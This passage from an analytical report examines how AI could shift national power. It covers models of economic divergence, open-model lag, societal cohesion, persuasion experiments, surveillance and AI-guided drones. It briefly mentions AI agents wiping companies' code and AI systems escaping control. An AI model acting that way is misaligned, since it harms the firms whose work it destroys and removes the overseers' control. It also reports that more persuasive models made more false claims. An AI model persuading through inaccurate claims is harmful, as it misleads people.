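Once the head starts have faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and the other terms decide what happens. Suppose hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would close if left alone. The leader uses AI more widely and learns from it. Its technology gap therefore heads for the level at which this learning just balances the follower's copying:

β·z = −λx·x, so x = β·z / (−λx)

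A technology gap of that size adds ρ·x to the deployment gap each year, while the follower's own adoption takes away −λz·z. The deployment gap grows if the addition is larger, which happens when

βρ > λx·λz

When people use AI more, it gets better, and better AI gets used more. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. A leader's economic lead grows when the loop is stronger than the tendency of rivals to catch up, and fades when it is weaker. A leader can therefore pull away even if its technology leaks and its AI does not improve itself.

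If hardware runs short, extra demand for AI no longer helps, because the leader can only run what its data centres can hold. It now has to turn income into hardware first. With fast capital, the income gap becomes x + h, so the hardware gap changes by μ·x + (λh + μ)·h a year. Putting in the technology gap that balances learning and copying, now β·h / (−λx), gives the second test. The gap grows if

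βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

This is the hardware moat, in which a leader earns more, builds more data centres, learns more from running them and earns more again. Slow capital changes little. It only delays the income gap when hardware is plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the list of conditions for stability is longer but still includes the same inequality.

Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario shows how much hardware matters. He sets all three λs to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05.

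Plentiful hardware: βρ = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, against 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The gap grows.

Scarce hardware: βμ = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, against 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. The gap shrinks.

In this scenario the deployment gap soon outgrows the hardware gap, so the test for scarce hardware applies and the lead fades, though very slowly. Solving the equations gives a decline of about 2 percent a year, which would halve the gap in roughly 30 years. The scenario's μ of 0.05 is also close to the 0.064 threshold, above which the lead would grow.

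The "development flywheel" scenario has faster copying (all three λs at −0.2) but much stronger feedback (β and ρ at 0.9, μ at 0.1). Both tests now give divergence, by 0.81 against 0.04 with plentiful hardware and by 0.09 against 0.02 with scarce hardware. Scarcity still slows the leader a great deal, and would cut the gap's growth from 70 percent a year to about 15 percent.

If λx is positive, the technology gap grows by itself because better AI builds better AI, which people often call an intelligence explosion. The leader then pulls further ahead under both tests. The right side of the first inequality is negative, so any feedback exceeds it, and the second test gives the same result within Sytsma's ranges.

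### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with fast and slow capital and with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. He drew each uncertain parameter at random from its range, with every value equally likely. Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. About half, 2,024 runs, reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. To open that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's whole output.

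The remaining runs, a little over a quarter, were diverging, but their leaders were on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years. That is not much more than the 22 percent lead that a one-point growth difference produced in the earlier example. A government in this position could easily mistake the divergence for ordinary competition.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast capital, 46 percent of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, and 62 percent did after a 24-month one. The length of the head start did not change how many runs converged, because it sets the initial size of the gap, while the feedback terms determine whether the gap grows or shrinks.

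Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 extreme runs. Of the other 82, the hardware moat accounted for 80 and the development flywheel for only two, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs out of hardware. Sytsma's plain-language essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

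He also tested how the follower could respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and supply chains, which weakens several feedback terms at once. In "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, certification and procurement rules to try to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The follower acts when the leader becomes five times as rich. Strong denial averted a 100-fold gap in 92.8 percent of the extreme runs without self-improving AI, but in only 11.5 percent of those with it. Containment averted the gap in 19.3 percent of the runs without self-improving AI and 0.8 percent of those with it.

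Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower started early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well from any of the early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial at the fivefold mark raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

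A follower may also be unable to carry out full-stack denial. China can withhold rare earths, but full-stack denial is much more like the American chip controls, which the current leader imposes on the follower.

### What the percentages depend on

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in 62.5 percent of draws, and every run with a positive λx diverges. Most of the divergence in the results therefore follows from the range he chose for λx. The share of runs with a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome.

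The results differ sharply between runs with and without self-improving AI. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were expected to include it, and 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, about 5 percent reached that gap and more than half converged. If only one run in ten had included self-improving AI, with everything else unchanged, about 13 percent of all runs would have reached a 100-fold gap instead of 51 percent. The model can be used to study the effects of self-improvement, but not to estimate how likely it is.

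The top of the λx range depends on several guesses. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, or 1.4 logarithmic units a year. Sytsma supposes that a leader with automated AI research would progress four times as fast, gaining an extra 4.2 units a year. He counts half of that gain as relevant to the wider economy and assumes that a quarter of that half would remain after the follower copied what it could. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the figure would be 0.21.

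Another problem with this step is that the calculation gives a fixed yearly increase in the technology gap, while in the model λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. Beyond that point, the leader accelerates in the model, which would not happen with a constant fourfold speed-up.

The weak results for denial are also partly due to its small assumed effect. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, so it turns λx negative only when λx starts below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the positive range. Denial was therefore bound to fail in most runs with self-improving AI. A harsher policy might do better, and a realistic one might do worse.

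Sytsma's assumption that AI can fully replace human labour also matters. In an appendix, he drops it and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. Extra AI adds less while people still do much of the work, but he expects this effect to weaken as AI does more of it. His argument holds only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1, far higher than the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software.

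Suppose the leader runs AI equal to eight workers for every person and the follower runs AI equal to two. If AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, the leader has three times as much effective labour, nine units against three. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, the leader has only 4 percent more under Sytsma's formula, because the same kind of scarce human work limits both blocs. AI that fits Sytsma's definition of AGI would remove that bottleneck, so his model describes a world after AGI much better than the present one.

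The equations are also linear, so the feedback stays equally strong as the gap widens. But a follower that is far behind has more to copy and might catch up faster. Sytsma accepts that fewer conditions would then lead to divergence, and that a gap that would otherwise grow endlessly could instead level off at a very large size. Even a finite gap would leave the follower at a serious disadvantage if it were 50-fold.

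Kang's point about China's much larger population also applies to the model, because its equations track income per person. An American economy five times as productive per person as China's would be only about 25 percent larger in total. By the GDP figures in Ding's exchange with Kang, Americans already produce about six times as much per person as Chinese people, even after decades of China catching up. Sytsma's fivefold warning threshold therefore makes sense only for a gap that AI has opened between blocs that started out equal.

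The model leaves out third countries that could sell the follower chips or join it against the leader. It also leaves out AI systems that fail, escape control or help criminals, though the country that deploys the most AI might suffer first. Sytsma replies that his results show "the direction and strength of competitive pressures" and hold only if developers solve the problem of control. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each country's progress does bring a risk of disaster. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's. It can also overtake the leader, so the question becomes which country leads rather than how large the lead grows.

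### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson reaches a similar question by a different route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AGI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because a country could turn output into more AI and robots, which are more labour, which produces more output. (He acknowledges that most economists expect no such acceleration.) He illustrates this with a formula:

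Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose A starts at $20 trillion and B at $10 trillion, and k is set so that A initially grows at 2 percent a year and B at 1 percent. After 25 years, A reaches $40 trillion and B $13.3 trillion. After 40 years, A reaches $100 trillion and B $16.7 trillion, so A's economy has gone from twice the size of B's to six times, with no advantage except its larger starting size. The formula makes A's economy infinite after 50 years, so it can only describe a phase that ends when technology or resources reach their limits.

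Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy, and the rest of the world together is about three times the size of the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States alone from about 25 percent to 70 percent.

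No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Gradual separation would reduce output less. He still thinks a leading country might accept some loss, since an economy that doubles every year would soon recover, and threatening to stop trading might win it better terms of trade.

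He finds the spread of technology the most serious objection. An American AI company would earn the most by selling its services to places that already have factories and skilled workers. In Germany, for example, American AI might show workers how to build better robots with existing machines. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies, and other democracies would resent being excluded.

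Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led coalition that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. This strategy is close to the opposite of Ding's advice to spread AI as widely as possible at home, because controls tight enough to keep technology from rivals would probably also slow its use by friendly companies.

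A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would have an overwhelming economic advantage. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of such resources. He also sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

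He even considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, though he thinks this unlikely. A company with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery would have to double it every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. He estimates that soon after AGI, such machinery would take about a year to double.

### How fast followers catch up

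Both arguments depend heavily on how fast followers copy, and the best current measurements come from AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies keep to themselves and sell access to. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models trailed by two to six months at launch. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

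Other measurements put followers further back. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by between four and 14 months over that period. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The choice of test explains part of the difference. According to *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, open models trail by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. The lag also varies by skill. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a predecessor of K3.1 Pro, performed well below the best models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary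 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The same scores can produce different lags, depending on how analysts define the lag. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier moves in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that measuring from the nearest frontier model, whether above or below the follower's score, makes the lag too long or too short, and recommends comparing smooth trend lines instead. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 open models have been four months behind on average, with scores eight points lower. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace an eight-point gap would be a lag of almost seven months rather than four.

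None of these lags gives λx directly. A follower that matches each new model after seven months is not closing the gap if the leader keeps advancing at the same speed. A steady lag suggests that copying and the leader's progress roughly offset each other, which fits neither a rapidly fading lead nor an explosion. But the same lag produces a larger gap in output when growth is faster. In economies growing at 2 percent a year, a seven-month lead puts the leader's output about 1 percent ahead. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year in both countries, the same lead would put it about 17 percent ahead.

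The lag may lengthen as American policy tightens. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and evasion of the controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. The upper half of its range is also longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

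Theft could undo such a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, with their current security, companies cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model, so a competitor could catch up without repeating the research. Very advanced AI might give a state a decisive advantage over rivals using today's systems, but not over a rival whose AI is only slightly worse.

America's leads in computing capacity and investment are much wider than its lead in models. Citing Stanford's AI Index, Caixin Global (2026) reports that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in performance, while the United States led in private AI investment with $285.9 billion. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma warns that closing the gap between models does not close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. A country can steal a model in an afternoon, but by his figures it needs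 at least two and a half years to build a chip plant. He adds that these gaps could favour China, which has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, and so might gain an advantage without having the best models.

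## How AI strengthens or weakens the society behind the state

China's ability to build quickly, which Sytsma counts as a possible advantage, depends partly on public cooperation. Any country that uses AI widely needs citizens who will accept new data centres and power lines, retrain for other work and trust software with their records. Social cohesion is the trust, shared identity and sense of opportunity that let a society act together and absorb shocks. It affects how many people a state can mobilise in a war, how much tax it can collect, and whether it can carry out reforms that hurt some of its supporters. A government can use force where cohesion is weak, but it then has to pay for policing.

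Suppose AI adds $600 billion a year to country A's output and $400 billion to country B's. People in A distrust their government and resist new taxes, so it collects only 15 percent of the gain, or $90 billion. B's government collects 30 percent, or $120 billion, so it has more new money for ships or schools even though A's economy gained more. Cohesion also matters when AI causes disruption. If automation eliminates many of a city's office jobs, people who expect help will probably tolerate the disruption longer than people who expect none.

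### Mazarr's seven characteristics

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, has studied which kinds of society win long rivalries. His research began as a study for the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office for long-range strategic analysis, and grew into the three-year project that RAND's *National Dynamism* describes. The team read comparative histories, wrote case studies of countries and empires, and reviewed hundreds of empirical studies on narrower questions. Mazarr (2022), in *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness*, lists seven characteristics that recur in the successful cases. The table adds the team's view of the United States at the time and marks the areas of greatest risk with an asterisk.

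| Characteristic | Meaning | The United States in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National ambition and will | A drive to achieve and a sense of national destiny, down to individual work habits | Weakening faith in the national project* |
| Unified national identity | A strong sense of belonging to one nation | Growing polarisation* |
| Shared opportunity | People can use their talents whatever their class, sex, race or family | Slowing social mobility and rising inequality* |
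| Active state | A capable government that creates the conditions for success without running everything | Large investments in some areas, gridlock in others |
| Effective institutions | Public and private bodies that make business and cooperation easier | Still effective, but losing legitimacy |
| Learning and adapting | An appetite for new ideas and a readiness to change in response | High by world standards, but stagnating* |
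| Diversity and pluralism | Many kinds of people and several overlapping centres of authority | Resilient, but government learns too little from local experiments |

Mazarr thinks the characteristics work best in combination. For example, wide opportunity brings better people into institutions, and good institutions protect opportunity. Each characteristic can also be taken too far, as when an active state stifles the private initiative it should support.

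RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) applies this research to AI and presents success as more a social challenge than a technological one. In a June 2026 interview for RAND (2026), Mazarr argued that France had scientists as inventive as Britain's at the start of the industrial revolution, but Britain pulled ahead because its entrepreneurs could find private capital and its networks of engineers experimented with the new machines. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years on reforms to child labour, workers' rights, the environment and politics. He sees a similar pattern in the Cold War, when many people thought after Sputnik that the Soviet Union was ahead in basic science, but the more open and adaptable societies won.

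This argument is stronger when technology spreads quickly. If a rival can match a new model within seven months, then the models themselves can't explain why one country is much more successful 30 years later. Schools, courts and trust between employers and workers are much harder to copy. (So are chip plants, which is a reason not to treat the whole contest as social.)

Mazarr expects most of the answers to come from outside Washington. British reform came from loose alliances of activists, aristocrats and well-known cultural figures, and he wants similar experiments from below, starting with education. He thinks Americans have a few years for this, compared with the decades the British had. RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026) lists his proposals for government, which include building AI expertise in the public sector and using AI alongside institutional reform to cut bureaucracy.

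### How AI could push a society either way

AI could strengthen national ambition by giving people something to be proud of. After DeepSeek's success, Chinese commentators wrote that the country was achieving its scientific ambitions. But people who expect a machine to take their job may stop trying, and people who let it think for them, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, may lose the habit of thinking for themselves. Mazarr worries that AI could make a few people enormously capable while everyone else loses drive. Such a country might look stronger for years, because its output and weapons would improve before the loss of ambition appeared in any statistic.

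AI could also expand or reduce shared opportunity. It can replace a junior clerk, or it can help someone without a lawyer challenge a decision by a local government office. Such help may work best while few people use it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes government as a loop that takes in information from the public, processes it and responds, and lists seven ways AI could weaken this loop, including by congesting the bureaucracy. If a million people send well-drafted appeals, the office will either slow down or use its own AI to read them, and the person without a lawyer may be no better off.

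AI's effect on a society's ability to learn and adapt depends heavily on schools. AI could tutor every pupil, but pupils could also hand in its answers as their own work. Mazarr says nobody has a good final answer on how education should change. In California, some students have refused when universities tried to make them use AI, and students often object to the electricity and water it consumes. Mazarr thinks China's central government has moved faster in ordering schools to teach AI, but he doesn't know how far schools have complied.

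### What the historical method can show

Mazarr describes the links between the seven characteristics and national success as a "demonstrated causal association", meaning consistent patterns that a range of evidence supports, but that have exceptions and are hard to quantify. His team found no country that rose to predominance and stayed there for long without strong national ambition. This suggests that ambition is necessary, but it can't be sufficient, because many ambitious countries have failed. Success also makes countries more ambitious, so some of the causation probably runs in that direction.

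Other theories fit the same history. In 1880, Britain scored 87 on the historian Paul Kennedy's index of industrialisation, compared with 38 for the United States, but Britain then fell behind in the age of mass production. Ding explains Britain's rise and decline by its supply of engineers. Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024), in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, explain them by how well British society and government suited each era. There have been too few great powers to separate the two explanations, since countries with many good engineers have often had careers open to talent and working institutions too. Mazarr and colleagues also argue that a society can have too much of any characteristic, which makes their account even harder to test, because a historian can blame a failure on either too little or too much. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* presents its conclusions about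 what each era demands as a hypothesis.

The 2022 assessment did not compare the United States with China, which limits its use for judging relative power. It found signs of stagnation in all seven American characteristics, but American companies still had the best AI models four years later. Mazarr is interested in what happens over decades, so this doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that his list is a poor guide to the next few years, though it is more useful for deciding what to measure.

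### Missing jobs and political division

Mazarr worries most that AI will deepen existing divisions by giving people another reason to feel that they have lost control, a feeling he illustrates with the Brexit slogan "take back control". Losing a career is an obvious cause of that feeling.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the country was 1.5 million white-collar jobs short of its pre-pandemic trend. According to Axios (*1m+ missing jobs*), white-collar employment had dropped by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment had grown by 4.4 million. Employers had mostly stopped hiring but had laid off few people.

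The labour economist Gad Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, estimates a shortfall twice that size for a group of white-collar industries that produce more than 40 percent of GDP. Employment in them grew by 1.9 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, and he extends that trend to 2026. His estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If underlying growth had slipped to 1.5 percent after 2019, the shortfall would be about 900,000 jobs smaller. Levanon regards 2 million as a cautious estimate.

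It is also unclear how many of these jobs are missing because of AI. The decline began in the spring of 2023, when very few American businesses used AI. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain the early decline better than AI does. AI may matter more now, especially for beginners. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute describes AI as reducing entry-level openings in office careers while creating new ways to move between jobs for people who are able to use them.

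A job loss of similar size has already changed American politics. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues studied the effect on voters by comparing areas whose industries competed directly with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not. Because local problems could also have caused job losses, they predicted each area's exposure to Chinese competition from the growth in China's exports to other rich countries.

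In the areas that lost most, Fox News gained viewers, political donations became more polarised, and Republicans became more likely to win seats in Congress. The economic shock pushed Americans further apart, as hard-hit places with white majorities tended to elect conservative Republicans and those where minorities were the majority tended to elect liberal Democrats.

AI may not repeat this pattern. Imports closed factories in particular towns, where everybody could see the damage, and many of the workers had no degree. Unfilled office vacancies are harder to see and more likely to affect graduates. Figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* imply that about 73 percent of graduates aged 22 to 27 have professional, managerial, financial or office-support jobs, compared with 29 percent of people the same age without degrees. Less educated workers may be gaining ground. The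 Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal headline about one of the best job markets in years for Americans without college degrees. If that continues, AI could narrow an old class division while creating a large group of disappointed graduates. The trade study is no guide to how they would vote. It also compares places with one another, so it offers little evidence about a shock that reaches the whole country at once.

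### Persuasion by conversation

AI can also affect cohesion by changing what people believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved people by about 9 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by about 16 points, and those who had started out opposed by 26.

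Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive versions also got more facts wrong. Roughly two-fifths of the effect remained a month later, so a 9-point shift would shrink to around 4 points.

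AI affects voting less when people already have firm views. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a model that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. When the team repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

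The participants had agreed to take part in a study and gave the model their attention for several minutes. A campaign or a foreign government would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot, which may be harder than persuading them. People already talk to the chatbots they use every day, so how these chatbots influence them depends largely on what the developers, or the governments that regulate the developers, want the chatbots to say.

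Persuasive AI doesn't necessarily weaken social cohesion. In Lin's experiment, both models moved voters towards the other side. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. A society whose members all consult the same accurate model might argue less about facts, but it could also end up with too few independent opinions. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* lists this homogenisation of beliefs as another of its seven threats.

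### Surveillance and stability

An authoritarian government can keep order without winning people's trust, and AI may make this easier. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest in China with millions of government procurement contracts. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras to use with it.

The researchers then tested whether buying facial recognition reduced unrest. They used differences in the weather, which make people more likely to protest on some days than on others. Simply comparing the number of protests before and after the purchases would be misleading, since unrest often dies down by itself. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

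The companies benefited too. After winning police contracts, they produced about 50% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. This is probably because a company that works for the police can train its algorithms on huge amounts of surveillance video, and what it learns is also useful for a shop or a bank. Unrest therefore leads to purchases that help both the regime and the industry, and the stronger industry then offers the regime better tools.

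The Chinese case suggests that political control and innovation can support each other in at least one technology, facial recognition. This seems to conflict with Mazarr's 2022 claim that state control of an economy or society is universally counterproductive for growth and innovation or for social health. But the finding may not extend far beyond facial recognition, which needs the kind of data police collect. Language models learn mostly from text, some of which a censor would want to remove.

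Fewer protests also don't show that people are content. Surveillance can make people hide their grievances from officials, who then have less warning of trouble. A regime might suppress small protests for years and still be unable to count on its citizens in a war. Beraja and colleagues measured public order, which is only one part of what a state needs from its society.

### How the public feels about AI

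Americans are much more wary of AI than Chinese people are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI products to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found a similar regional divide across 32 countries, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in North America and Europe. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Most Democrats and most Republicans said it was too fast, so AI is not yet a partisan dispute.

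The real gap is probably smaller. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Chinese people also have reasons to be careful about criticising something their government promotes.

Public attitudes can slow AI adoption. Workers may avoid a tool, parents may keep it out of schools, and residents may block a data centre. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes that someone apparently opposed to a data centre fired shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations lists public perception, along with chips and water, among the things a country needs to lead in AI development.

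But poll answers can be a poor guide to what people do. American firms' use of AI rose by about seven percentage points in under a year while the public remained uneasy. Employers often decide whether to adopt AI, and worried employees may use it because they are afraid of falling behind. Favourable attitudes help most where adoption is voluntary, as in small firms and households, but they can also lead a country to install systems that nobody has tested properly. For Americans, Mazarr proposes basic education about AI and visible public oversight, so that people feel somebody is looking after their interests.

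### Jackson's case for net benefits

Jackson, a researcher at RAND, divides the AI competition into five races. He thinks the winner will be the country that benefits most after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption, and that being first matters less. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex system combine in ways its designers did not foresee. If the system's parts are tightly linked, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. AI agents act quickly and unpredictably, and companies are connecting them to systems that are already complex and tightly linked.

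AI accidents have already happened, including cases in which agents wiped companies' code. In a Deloitte survey of firms already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve AI, crashed Windows computers around the world and cost American firms more than $5 billion. Jackson expects AI incidents to spread through the same kinds of connections.

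He describes four possible futures. The benefits of AI are large in all four, but the costs range from small to far greater than the benefits. He then imagines a winner, which gets advanced AI first, and a runner-up, which gets it later but has 5 percent lower costs. In the two middle futures, where costs are slightly below or slightly above benefits, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner.

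Jackson's illustration has no numbers on it, but the arithmetic is simple. Call the yearly benefit 1, let c be the winner's yearly cost, and let T be the runner-up's delay in years. By year t the winner has accumulated (1 − c)·t and the runner-up (1 − 0.95c)·(t − T). The runner-up moves ahead when

t > T·(20/c − 19)

With a two-year delay, the waiting times are:

| Share of the benefits lost to costs | Years until the runner-up is ahead |
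|---|---|
| 90 percent | 6 |
| 50 percent | 42 |
| 10 percent | 362 |

The small advantage therefore matters only if the damage AI does nearly cancels its benefits. Jackson accepts that the incidents so far have been fairly cheap and have mostly hurt those who caused them. In the earlier example, country A gained $600 billion a year from AI. It would take about 120 incidents a year, each as costly as the CrowdStrike outage was in America, to wipe that out.

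Jackson's argument works better if countries differ more in how well they handle accidents. If costs take 30 percent of the winner's benefits and the runner-up can halve its own costs, the runner-up catches up in about 11 years. Such a difference is plausible. Some of the measures he recommends look simple, such as limiting how many orders an agent can place in an hour. Others would use up part of the saving. Jackson accepts, for example, that keeping a manual way to run the power grid alongside the automated one costs money. The winner could adopt the same measures, but Jackson's example doesn't account for this because it holds both countries' costs constant.

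His example also leaves out reinvestment. Suppose each country's benefits and costs grow by 10 percent a year from the day it starts. The runner-up always remains two years behind in that growth, and a 5 percent cost advantage lets it catch up only if costs exceed about 81 percent of benefits. The stronger feedback in Sytsma's model would make a head start even more valuable.

In the future where a country loses more from AI than it gains, it could stop using AI. It would keep losing only if rivals' AI caused the damage, or if competition forced it to keep using its own. Resilience would then help every country, including those that never adopted advanced AI. Jackson recognises that the winner's accidents might harm a runner-up while it waits, which would delay any overtaking.

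Being first still counts for more as long as accidents do little damage. The harms most likely to change this are hard to put a monetary value on, because they include unrest, violence and lost trust in government. Jackson argues that helping displaced workers could give a country an advantage as well as provide a social service. But he deliberately leaves out of his four futures how gains and losses are divided within a country. A country could have a large net gain on his measure even if most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies and most of the losses fell on graduates who can't find a first job.

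## How AI changes military strength

An armed force can gain from AI long before its country's economy or society changes, because it can add software to drones, cameras and workshops it already has. The best-measured gain so far comes from the war in Ukraine, where a fairly simple program flies a drone for the last few hundred metres of its attack.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of small explosive drones. A pilot several kilometres away steers using live video from the drone. Jamming the radio link with noise can cut the video before the drone hits. With AI guidance, the pilot still finds and selects the target, but image-recognition software on the drone then tracks the target and steers towards it even if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000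 metres and that pilots need only 30 minutes of training.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 percent without this guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. An army therefore needs five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but only one or two guided ones. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $200, then at hit rates of 15 and 75 percent, a hit costs about $3,300 with ordinary drones and $930 with guided ones. But if nobody is jamming and a good pilot hits half the time, a hit with ordinary drones costs only $1,000, so the guidance saves little money.

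Wartime hit rates are hard to compare because commanders may give the newest drones to their best crews, which would make the guidance look better than it is, or save them for heavily jammed targets, which would make it look worse. But pilots' accounts support Bondar's figures. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot describes a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and says that "we simply could not hit it" without the extra guidance.

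Breaking Defense (2025) reports that at first only about 10,000 of Ukraine's drones, or 0.5 percent, had guidance. It cites Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. Both percentages imply a total of about two million drones. If half of them become three or four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, far below the article's claim of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

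The success of drones is also poor evidence that AI adds to military strength. *Engines of war* cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defence institute, that short-range drones account for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Cheap airframes, cameras and human pilots probably explain most of that success, since AI guidance began to spread widely only in 2025. Trench Art, a website that covers the war, reports that the guidance came first to short-range drones and then, in 2026, to fixed-wing drones with a longer range. It also reports that the guidance has largely solved the problem of jamming.

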